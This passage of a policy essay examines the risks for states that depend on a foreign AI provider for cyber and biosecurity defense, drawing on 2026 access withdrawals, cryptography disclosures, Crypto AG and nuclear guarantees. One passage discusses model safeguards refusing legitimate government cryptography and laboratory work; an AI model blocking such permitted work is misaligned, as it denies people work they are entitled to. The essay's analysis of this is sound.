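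This is a convincing reading of the first letter, but it explains the exemptions less well. Once the government could choose who regained access to Mythos 5, it put American organizations first. That is understandable for an American government, and foreign defenders should expect the same in a more serious emergency. Christakis also accepts that the dependence is real. One government made the decision, reportedly with a ninety-minute ultimatum and without consulting its allies.

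### The UK AI Security Institute in September and October 2026

AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on September 1 for approved American organizations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so this wasn't obviously a general policy.

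On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model and that "they're American companies". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

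On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarizes the report, which credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed the change to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

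Britain lost less than other countries had in June, because AISI tests models and does not use them to defend networks. But early test results give a state time to prepare. If American systems must be secure first, the United States uses part of that time while its allies wait. The provider's policy then delays access even when nobody refuses it outright.

Britain was also about as well placed as a receiving state can be, because it is a close ally with an institute whose work the companies value and a minister whom officials in Washington will listen to. A smaller country would have less to bargain with and might not learn that a company had received such a request.

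### Why average reliability misleads

How often a provider has cut off access in the past is a poor guide to its reliability if it is most likely to do so when the state most needs the tools. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a state has a crisis, meaning a serious attack or confrontation, in 10% of years, and that the chance of withdrawal is 2% in an ordinary year and 30% in a crisis year.

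| Kind of year | Share of all years | Chance of withdrawal | Chance that access survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Crisis | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| All years together | 100% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

If one year in ten is a crisis year, and the chance of withdrawal is 30% in a crisis year and 2% in any other, the overall chance is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% a year. Access therefore continues in about 95% of all years, but in only 70% of crisis years. More than 60% of withdrawals happen in crisis years, when they do most harm.

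A second provider that withdrew access in 4.8% of years, at the same rate whether or not there was a crisis, would have the same average record as the first. A crisis and a withdrawal would coincide in 0.48% of years with the second provider, compared with 3% with the first. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one such year would be about 9% with the second provider and 46% with the first.

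A good record in quiet times does little to tell these providers apart. If the chance of withdrawal is 2% in each ordinary year, a state has an 82% chance of keeping access for ten such years, and it would still know almost nothing about the 30% figure.

We can use the same numbers to compare shared defenses with a national alternative. Suppose that a hosted frontier model would stop 80% of serious attacks and that a weaker model on the state's own computers would stop 60%. In ordinary years the hosted model is clearly better, stopping about 78% even after allowing for withdrawal. In crisis years it stops only 56% (0.7 × 80%), slightly less than the local model. A state that normally uses the hosted model and switches to the local one after a withdrawal stops 74% in crisis years (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60%). This is better than using either model alone, provided that the state has already set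 up and tested the local model.

Withdrawals are likely to cluster in crises, for several reasons. During a large wave of attacks, the provider would need its computing power at home. A government that discovers a dangerous new use of a model may restrict the model just when attackers have begun to exploit that use. The provider might also disagree with the receiving state about the crisis itself and use access as leverage.

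The 2026 cases do not show this pattern directly, since neither arose from a dispute with the states that lost access. The June order came from fear of a jailbreak and perhaps from a quarrel with Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The September request was made so that models could be tested at home first. Neither case coincided with a known emergency in the countries affected.

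Both cases do fit the weaker claim that a provider puts its own security first when it is alarmed, which will often be when other states are in danger too. Two restrictions in four months, without a crisis in the countries affected, also make the 2% in the first row of the table look optimistic for ordinary years, at least if partial withdrawals count. Better evidence about crisis years has to come from older services that states have shared in wartime, such as satellite navigation.

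### What survives a withdrawal and what decays

A state that loses hosted access keeps every fix it has installed and the list of flaws the model has already found. That list may be very useful, because repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. A ministry with a three-month backlog of repairs can keep working through it during an 18-day shutdown and lose little, as long as it does not depend on the model to write the repairs.

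Trained staff also remain, and those who understand why a flaw was dangerous can look for similar ones with a weaker model or by hand. Staff will have much less to do once the model's reports stop if they have only learned to pass them on.

After access is withdrawn, models on the state's own hardware keep running, and the provider's older models may remain available. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report, so the immediate loss was probably small for many defenders. It would have been greater if the withdrawn model had been as far ahead of Opus 4.8 as GPT-6 Astra was of GPT-5.6 Sol.

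Other protection stops on the day of the withdrawal. If an agency uses a hosted model to search its login and traffic records for intruders, that search stops unless the agency has a replacement ready. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June some businesses stopped mid-task because they had built the models into their daily work. Finding every affected system can also take time. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns in its client advice *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that programs may call a model indirectly or switch to the newest version automatically. It also recommends checking rules on data handling and validation before sending the work to another model. A state that leaves these checks until a crisis will be without the tool for longer.

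The state's own software loses its protection more slowly, as programmers add code that nobody has searched with a frontier model. If a tax authority replaces 3% of its code each month, about 17% will be new after six months. A weaker model can check the new code for familiar kinds of flaws but will miss some that a frontier model would find.

Old code can become less safe even if nobody touches it, because a newer model may discover a method of attack that no earlier search looked for. A clean result from March is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe from attackers in September, and a state can't store protection against methods that haven't been discovered yet.

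The formula for the exposure window gives a rough estimate of the effect of a withdrawal. If the withdrawal begins before the state has used a new tool, each month without access adds a month to the delay before its defenders can start work. An 18-day withdrawal adds at most 18 days, which matters only if the defenders did not have that much time to spare.

A long withdrawal can leave a state exposed to attack for months longer, but open-weight models limit the delay. They match a given frontier ability roughly three to eight months later, and a state with suitable hardware can then run one itself. Suppose that shared tools normally arrive two months after the frontier reaches an ability, and that repairs take another three. Against an attacker at the frontier, the state is exposed for five months with shared tools, and for six to eleven if it has to wait for an open model.

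The limit holds only while someone keeps publishing good open models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if attackers used open models against Chinese interests.

### Chokepoints

A provider can gain from being able to withdraw access even if it never does. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on an account by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied networks such as the messaging system banks use for international payments. Many countries depend on these networks, but a few central points carry most of the traffic. A state that controls one of these points can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

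In frontier AI, the central points are a few companies' models and the data centers that run them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June directive as the closing of a chokepoint. If Christakis is right about the motive, Washington did not close it to pressure anyone. Even so, other governments now know that Washington can do this in an afternoon, and they may consider that when they next disagree with the United States. The French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

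Surveillance is a less obvious risk of using a hosted model, because the provider can see what a state asks it. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study misuse. That is a sound security reason, and there is no evidence that the US government used the data to learn about other states' weaknesses. But a record of what a foreign agency asked a model to repair would be valuable to any intelligence service, and it would still exist after the agency lost access to the model.

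One reply to the chokepoint argument is that American AI companies need foreign customers. They have borrowed and spent far ahead of their earnings, so they depend on investors' confidence. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted to settle the June dispute quickly, because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

This probably protects states against a general shutdown, but it does much less to protect a single small state from being cut off alone. The June order also took Fable 5 away from American users, and from a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Cutting off one country's ministries would cost the company little revenue, and few Americans would notice. How quickly the government lifted a worldwide ban is therefore weak evidence about how long a targeted one would last.

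Both restrictions in 2026 were short. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the British institute waited about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1 until the reported reversal. If an 18-day outage and an attack each fell at random within a year, the attack would have about a 5% chance of beginning during the outage. Many states could tolerate that risk. But if the outage and the attack have a common cause, or if attackers wait for an outage, the chance is much higher and the short duration gives little reassurance.

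The most important restraint on a provider may be that its allies can go elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "Coercion invites exit", and that repeated coercion speeds it up. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the June ban sent European and Asian customers looking for more dependable suppliers, and that Chinese open models attract them because no country can suddenly ban their use. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise says that countries which fear withdrawal may turn to Chinese AI. Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned a month later that the US would "lose the AI race" by tying down American companies with rules.

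These are good reasons for the United States not to withdraw access carelessly. They may count for less in an emergency, when a government cares more about the coming week than about its companies' market share in five years. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the United States has no standard process for judging the risks of a frontier model and no proportionate remedies, so when something goes wrong it resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. A government that has only these blunt tools can cut off its allies unintentionally.

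Leaving is also harder for a state that has accepted the bargain. It has promised not to build frontier models, and after some years of hosted access it may have few people who could. It could leave for open models that are some months behind, or for a rival provider that could treat it the same way. The first provider would lose a customer but would not face a new competitor for years. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps its side of the deal because it fears a new competitor.

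## Who decides which threats the shared defenses address

A state can have the newest tools, keep them for as long as it likes and still be protected against the wrong threats. Choosing which attackers to prepare for and which systems to examine first depends on a threat model, a working list of who might attack, what they would attack and how. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, publishes a version of its threat model in its annual review, most recently in *Understanding the threat* (2026). A state that relies on shared defenses can also write a threat model, but the provider follows the provider's own model when making these choices.

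### The choices a provider makes before help arrives

A provider naturally studies the attackers that threaten it. For the United States these are mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and many receiving states fear the same countries. But the most likely attacker of a receiving state may be another partner of the provider. In May 2017 hackers posted false quotations from Qatar's emir on the state news agency's website, which helped set off a blockade of the country. The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials held the United Arab Emirates responsible; the Emirates denied responsibility. Both countries host American forces, so Washington might have hesitated to give either one tools aimed at the other. In biosecurity, a provider may concentrate on terrorists who want to start a pandemic, while a country that depends on beef exports also has to worry about someone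 bringing in foot-and-mouth disease.

The provider also chooses what to examine. Anthropic picked Glasswing partners whose code many people depend on, which is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. By that measure, the Ukrainian tax-filing software M.E.Doc would have been far down the list in 2017. That June, Russian military hackers hid the malicious code now known as NotPetya in one of its updates. It disabled companies across Ukraine and spread to multinationals such as Maersk, causing damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. A careful check of M.E.Doc and its update servers would have greatly helped Ukraine and, as it turned out, companies elsewhere. Lassa fever is a similar case in medicine. It kills people in Nigeria every year but reaches the United States only with an occasional traveler, so an American program would have little reason to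 put it first.

The provider decides how much to disclose about the threats it finds. It may keep quiet about a software flaw because no fix exists yet, or because its own spies are using the flaw. If its scientists learn that a mutation lets a virus escape a vaccine, publishing the mutation could help an attacker, but a state that has stockpiled the vaccine would still want to know.

The order in which the provider warns people also matters. Operators of American power stations will probably hear of a flaw before operators elsewhere. A government that gets the first warning of an outbreak can order masks and test kits before others start competing for them.

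Finally, the provider decides what its model will refuse to do. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A government that wants to test its own encryption has to make much the same requests as an attacker, so these safeguards may block it too. Safeguards against biological weapons can similarly block a public laboratory that is designing a test for a dangerous virus.

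A provider acting in good faith could make all of these choices, because it has limited staff and computing power and its voters expect it to protect them first.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, is safe only while nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time. If someone discovers a much faster way to do this, every product that uses RSA becomes weaker at once. Vendors can't fix RSA itself, so users have to switch to another method, which can take a large organization years.

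On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

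Some others learned more in private. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the American internet company Cloudflare, as writing that the company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. Britain's NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms. He told journalists that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA", so even a briefed ally left it to the provider to explain the secrecy.

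The European Union seems to have known much less. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of a Politico report, describes European officials trying to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europe to keep learning the most important facts late.

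### What a state could do without a briefing

A government that knew only the public statements could still do most of what it needed to. The NSA publicly recommended post-quantum methods that anyone can use, and the companies confirmed that the American standards for these methods do not share the weaknesses. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also listed encryption methods for operators to find and remove, including some that websites commonly use. Prince advised assuming that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of older methods, but this advice did not reveal which algorithm was weak.

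The state could begin with secrets that have to last. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. A diplomatic cable that will still be sensitive in 2040 therefore needs better encryption now, while a password that expires next month can wait. The state could also follow the advice in NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) and build systems that let it replace an encryption method without rebuilding everything around it, which would help with later discoveries too.

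Much of the move to post-quantum protection would happen without the government deciding anything. About 70% of British internet traffic already has it, Whitehouse said, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The large technology companies supply much the same browsers and phones in other countries.

The state could learn something from how the informed parties behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Britain, which also had inside information, kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. These signals conflict somewhat, and each can be explained without the inside information. The companies are rich, have modern systems and are unusually attractive targets, while Britain has to set a date that hospitals and railways can meet. An outsider can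 conclude that the matter is serious and that nobody expects an immediate collapse, but not much more.

The outsider lacks a way to set priorities. Suppose a government has 1,000 systems to convert, 100 of which use the weak algorithm, and it can convert 20 a month. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can convert those 100 first and finish them in five months. If it works in random order, it will have converted only about 10 of them by then, and the last may wait more than four years. A briefing would be worth less if nearly every system used the weak algorithm, because the order would then hardly matter.

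The unbriefed state also can't tell whether an enemy can already read messages it sent last year. If so, the state might need to move a source to safety or change a military plan, because better encryption would not protect messages already sent. It also can't work out how much an attack would cost, so it doesn't know whether to expect one from a criminal gang or only from a great power. Whitehouse did say publicly that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit the discovery. Some countries also use encryption methods they designed themselves. If one of these relies on similar mathematics, it may have the same weakness, and the provider may never have checked it.

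A more basic confusion arose in the first days because the NSA did not make clear whether its warning was related to a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum methods, which Anthropic had published on November 30. A state that connected the two might have stopped moving to the methods it should have been adopting. Whitehouse cleared this up for everyone on December 3, so the damage was probably small, but the episode shows how a partial warning can mislead.

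### Reasons for secrecy and their limits

There are good reasons to keep such findings secret. Naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and publishing the method would let them begin attacks before most users had switched to a replacement. Replacing encryption across an economy takes far longer than installing an ordinary update, so users could remain exposed for years.

Anthropic's conduct earlier in the year suggests that it does not keep findings secret out of habit. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in real use. A receiving state should want a company to publish findings when disclosure is harmless and withhold them when it is dangerous,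 as Anthropic did.

Secrecy from the public is easier to justify than secrecy from other governments, as Britain's briefing shows. But each additional government briefed adds some risk of a leak. If each one independently had a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five governments and 64% with fifty. A provider with no ill will toward a small state could still leave it out for this reason, and the state would find the reasoning hard to rebut.

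In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA and two other American agencies promised to upgrade digital infrastructure "with the interests of the American people front of mind". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, objects to how they handled the disclosure. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he thinks the main public voice should be NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, rather than the NSA.

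Since then the NSA's role has grown. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that the agency is considering rules for AI research on cryptography, which could require researchers to hold security clearances and give the NSA a first look at their findings. According to the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the effort to a secret regulatory regime. For a receiving state, a pause means nobody at these companies is looking for further cryptographic weaknesses on its behalf. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so others may keep looking.

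### When the provider also attacks

The NSA protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, so a flaw that endangers the systems it protects can also help it spy if left unrepaired. If the agency sees a new flaw first, it can learn to exploit it before anyone else has begun to defend against it. Grimm reports that the NSA carries out cyberattacks with Mythos, the same model that Anthropic offers to defenders. If that is right, the agency now uses one tool for both jobs. This is a press report, and it does not show that the NSA has kept any flaw from Anthropic's partners.

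The United States has a formal procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, when an agency learns of a flaw that neither the public nor the vendor knows about, it submits the flaw for review and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat. Representatives of ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Commerce and State, try to agree and vote if they can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

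The board considers how widely the product is used, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage an attack would do and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The board can disclose a flaw partially, for example by publishing protective advice without describing the flaw or by telling allied governments in secret. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

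Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flaw is worth 10 units to American intelligence and a hostile power has a 20% chance of finding it within a year. If that discovery would cause American users 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20, which exceeds the flaw's value, so the board should disclose it. If the flaw is instead in a program used only in the receiving state, that state would suffer the 100 units, and Americans might suffer 5 from damage that spreads. The expected harm to Americans is then 1, and a board that counts mainly American interests will keep the flaw secret. AI makes it more likely that someone else finds a given flaw, which is a good general argument for disclosure. But even if the chance rose to 60%, the expected harm to Americans would be only 3, still less than the flaw's value of 10.

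The board's concern for foreign relations could change this result, especially for a close ally. But no foreign government has a seat on the board, and outsiders can hardly check its record. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but it did not report how many they kept secret. Agreements with private or foreign partners can also restrict what the government may disclose, so a finding that an AI company shares in confidence might not go through the usual review. Soghoian thinks the process does not balance secrecy and safety fairly.

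Keeping a software flaw secret has caused serious harm before. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until hackers obtained EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the hackers published the tool in April. Many users still had not installed the patch when EternalBlue helped the WannaCry attack spread through British hospitals in May and NotPetya spread from the Ukrainian tax program in June. Britain and Ukraine were both harmed by the decision to keep the flaw secret, which only the American government could make.

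### Crypto AG

The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, went further than keeping quiet about flaws and built weaknesses into the protection they sold. In 1970 they secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines for more than 120 countries, through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They arranged for many of the machines to use weakened encryption so that they could read the customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the secret purchase in February 2020.

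The buyers included Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American governments. According to the Post, the Americans also wanted to spy on NATO allies such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which made the Germans uneasy.

Crypto AG is an imperfect comparison for shared defenses because its customers believed they were buying from a neutral Swiss firm, while a state that accepts an American AI model knows who its provider is and can plan for that. The machines probably also kept out many eavesdroppers who did not know the weakness. If Pakistan could not read India's messages, India got some of the protection it had paid for, even though the United States was reading them. A rigged tool can therefore be better than none for a state whose main enemy is not the provider, but it is worse than none for a state that mainly worries about the provider, because it encourages that state to write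 down things it would otherwise have kept to itself.

No public evidence suggests that an AI company has rigged a defensive model in this way. A company caught doing so would lose its foreign customers, which is a strong deterrent. But Crypto AG also depended on foreign customers, and its owners kept the rigging secret for decades.

### What a state has to reveal to be defended

A provider can help protect a state's own systems only if it knows something about them. To search a tax authority's code for flaws, a hosted model has to read the code, and it produces a list of ways to break in. Anyone with access to that list could use it until the authority repairs the flaws. After that, most of the list is worthless to a spy, but the code also reveals things that stay useful for longer, such as how the system fits together and which old components it depends on.

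Searching for intruders exposes even more, because the login and traffic records show who communicates with whom, when staff work and which systems nobody monitors. A provider has to be able to see a ministry's network to find a spy in it, so the service is hard to separate from the kind of surveillance that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

A country that reports a disease outbreak often risks harm from how other countries react. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travelers from southern Africa. Indonesia had earlier worried about what it would get in return for its data. In early 2007 it stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to laboratories working with the World Health Organization, after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop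 a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Its refusal led to a 2011 international agreement that linked sharing flu samples to receiving some of the vaccines. But for several years the world knew less about a dangerous virus, so a state that protects its data can also make everyone, including itself, less safe.

A state can limit what it reveals. For common software, it needs only finished patches, and receiving them exposes nothing. It can check its military code with an open-weight model on its own computers and use the stronger hosted model for less sensitive systems, such as a benefits register. But then the code it most wants to hide gets the weaker search for flaws.

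### What a provider sees that a small state cannot

A small state that relies on its own judgment also has blind spots, and they are probably larger. An American AI company sees attempts from all over the world to misuse its models. Anthropic, for example, discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, where a single target might have noticed only one strange login. A state that has never suffered a certain kind of attack may leave it off its list of threats.

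Most of the threats on the two lists are also the same. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter of August 2026 in which more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter was about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. Every country has these facilities, and they often run on the same operating systems and use equipment from the same manufacturers. The AI-assisted attacks in Britain in the autumn of 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses, and a provider could help against them without knowing anything particular about Britain.

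The December findings also support this reply. They came from unreleased frontier models, so a state with only an open-weight model of its own would probably not have made them. Without the American research, it would have kept using the weak methods until an attacker found the problem. The public warning was vague, but it was much more useful to such a state than no warning.

However, that warning reached everyone, including countries the United States had not promised to help. A state that had given up frontier AI in return for shared defenses could reasonably expect more, most obviously the kind of briefing that Britain received.

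A provider's wide view also has predictable gaps. It sees most where its companies have customers and its agencies have targets. Few people outside Ukraine had reason to think about the accounting software M.E.Doc, while any Ukrainian accountant could have explained how many businesses depended on it. A state can therefore rely on the provider for common threats and keep a short list of its own for the rest. Even if that list covers only 5% of attacks, these may include the ones an enemy has designed specifically for that state.

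### How much expertise a state needs to check the help

Crypto AG's customers would have benefited from independent advice. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina correctly suspected that its Crypto AG machines had let the British read its messages. According to the Post, the company sent a mathematician to Buenos Aires, who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable. Argentina accepted this explanation and kept buying from the company.

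A state can do better than this without building a frontier model. Britain's AISI, which builds none, writes its own tests and publishes much of what it finds. Britain used its simulated network, Zero Energy, to learn how much difference one generation of models could make, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI's description of its own product.

A smaller team could adapt this approach to the state's own systems, for example by planting 50 flaws in a copy of the tax authority's software and counting how many the shared tool finds. Even a tool that finds 45 could leave the state exposed if all five misses are in the oldest part of the program, where an enemy would probably start. The provider is unlikely to run this test, because it does not know which part of the program matters most.

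The team can also estimate how many real flaws remain undiscovered by searching the same code with two models. For example, if the provider's model finds 80 flaws, an open-weight model finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, then the provider's model has found 80% of the flaws the other model found. If it has also found 80% of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together the models have found 90 different flaws, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that the models search independently. In practice, both will tend to find the easy flaws, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

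Both methods are good at exposing a weak tool but much worse at exposing a provider that hides flaws on purpose. A provider that wanted to keep one way into the tax system could report every other flaw, including all 50 planted ones, and get a perfect score. The best chance of catching it is for another model to find the flaw it left out. It would help if that model came from a developer with no reason to protect the first provider's spies, so a Chinese open-weight model might be a useful check on an American service, and vice versa. Even then, one missing flaw would not prove bad faith, because models also miss flaws by accident.

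Some findings are easier to check than others. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) illustrates this with Anthropic's July discoveries. The attack on HAWK recovers secret keys within hours on a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The attack on AES only somewhat shortens a very long calculation, which is still too long for anyone to confirm the attack by running it to the end. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts still have to make sure it proves the theorem that matters. A state with no cryptographers of its own would have to take a claim like the AES one on trust.

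A state therefore needs at least a group of people who know its important systems, can test a model on them and can tell whether a proposed repair is sound. It also needs a few specialists in fields such as cryptography and virology, or reliable access to them in a friendly country. This is far less than a frontier laboratory needs, but a small country may still struggle to pay these people enough to keep them.

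Even a good institute can test only what it is allowed to see. AISI depends on companies for early access to their models, and in September 2026 the White House asked those companies to let American officials test the models first. In the December case, Britain's experts could confirm the discovery because the United States had told them about it. An equally capable team in a country the United States had not briefed could not have done so.

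## Nuclear guarantees: when protection by an ally replaced a national weapon

A state that cannot fully check its provider still has to decide whether to rely on it. America's allies have faced that decision about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and their choices are the longest record of states accepting protection in place of their own capability. Under a nuclear guarantee, often called a nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons. The United States protects its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia this way, and only Britain and France among them have built nuclear weapons.

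### How a guarantee works and why allies doubt it

A state can deter an attack by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm afterward (Ryu 2025, *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in a Shifting Global Order*). Nuclear guarantees work mainly by punishment, so the attacker has to believe that the protecting ally would retaliate.

A guarantee can deter an attacker who thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit by seizing a neighbor and lose 20 if the neighbor's ally retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is p, the attack is worth (1 − p) − 20p on average, which is negative once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the late 1960s, similarly said that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. A protected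 country can therefore have good reason to worry even while the guarantee is working.

France made the best-known case for doubting the American guarantee. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, an American president who retaliated on an ally's behalf might lose American cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. De Gaulle thought no state would accept its own destruction for another's sake, and that only a French bomb could reliably protect France.

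The provider can't solve this simply by promising more. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) explains that an ally with a very strong guarantee may take more risks in its own quarrels and drag the provider into a war, while one with a weak guarantee fears abandonment. Since nobody can enforce the promise, allies look for physical evidence that the provider will keep it. Lanoszka argues that they pay most attention to the provider's conventional troops on their territory, more than to nuclear weapons based there. The troops can fight, and if an attacker killed them, the provider would find it hard to stay out of the war.

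### The statistical evidence

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea. In statistical studies of this kind, researchers usually treat each country in each year as one observation. They then test whether countries with a guarantee are less likely to explore the idea of a bomb, pursue one in an active program or acquire one, after accounting for factors such as dangerous rivals and industrial capacity.

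Earlier studies disagreed about whether security guarantees affected the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Bleek and Lorber improved the data, explained why earlier results conflicted, and found that countries with guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig call this relationship robust, meaning that it held when the analysis changed, though the effect could still be small.

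Raw counts suggest that many countries remained interested in nuclear weapons despite having a guarantee. In *Article Review 50*, a review of research by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, Miller (2016) cites a count in which 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War (44%) explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Lanoszka counts five of fourteen NATO allies that had at least considered acquiring them by the 1970s, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Lanoszka also cites a later check of the statistical findings, which found only a weak correlation between alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons.

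Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a weapons program. Lanoszka objects that commonly used data count Indonesia as having had a program because of what its leaders said, but omit West Germany, Japan and Italy, which tried to acquire the means of making bomb material. Those three were American allies and Indonesia was not, so both errors make guarantees look more effective than they were.

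A more serious difficulty is that the United States did not give guarantees at random, so comparing states that had them with states that didn't can mislead. Suppose that without a guarantee 40% of badly threatened states would start a weapons program, compared with 5% of safe ones, and that a guarantee halves the chance. If the threatened states get guarantees and the safe ones don't, 20% of the threatened states will start a program, compared with 5% of the safe ones. Guarantees would then seem to cause weapons programs, although they had halved the risk. If guarantees instead go to states that have already decided against the bomb, they will look very successful even if they do nothing.

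Both kinds of selection probably occurred. West Germany and South Korea, which faced hostile armies across their borders, were among the most threatened states in the world. Norway, by Lanoszka's account, did not seek nuclear weapons largely because of domestic politics, so its restraint is weak evidence of the guarantee's effect. The United States may also have reassured an ally more firmly when it suspected a weapons program, which would again make guarantees look ineffective.

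An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses what to tell each person. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had abandoned their country unconditionally, and to 2.18 when they imagined that it had threatened to do so unless their country spent more on defense. Both increases are modest and left the average below the midpoint of the scale. But these ratings may be a poor guide to what a government would do if the United States actually made such an announcement.

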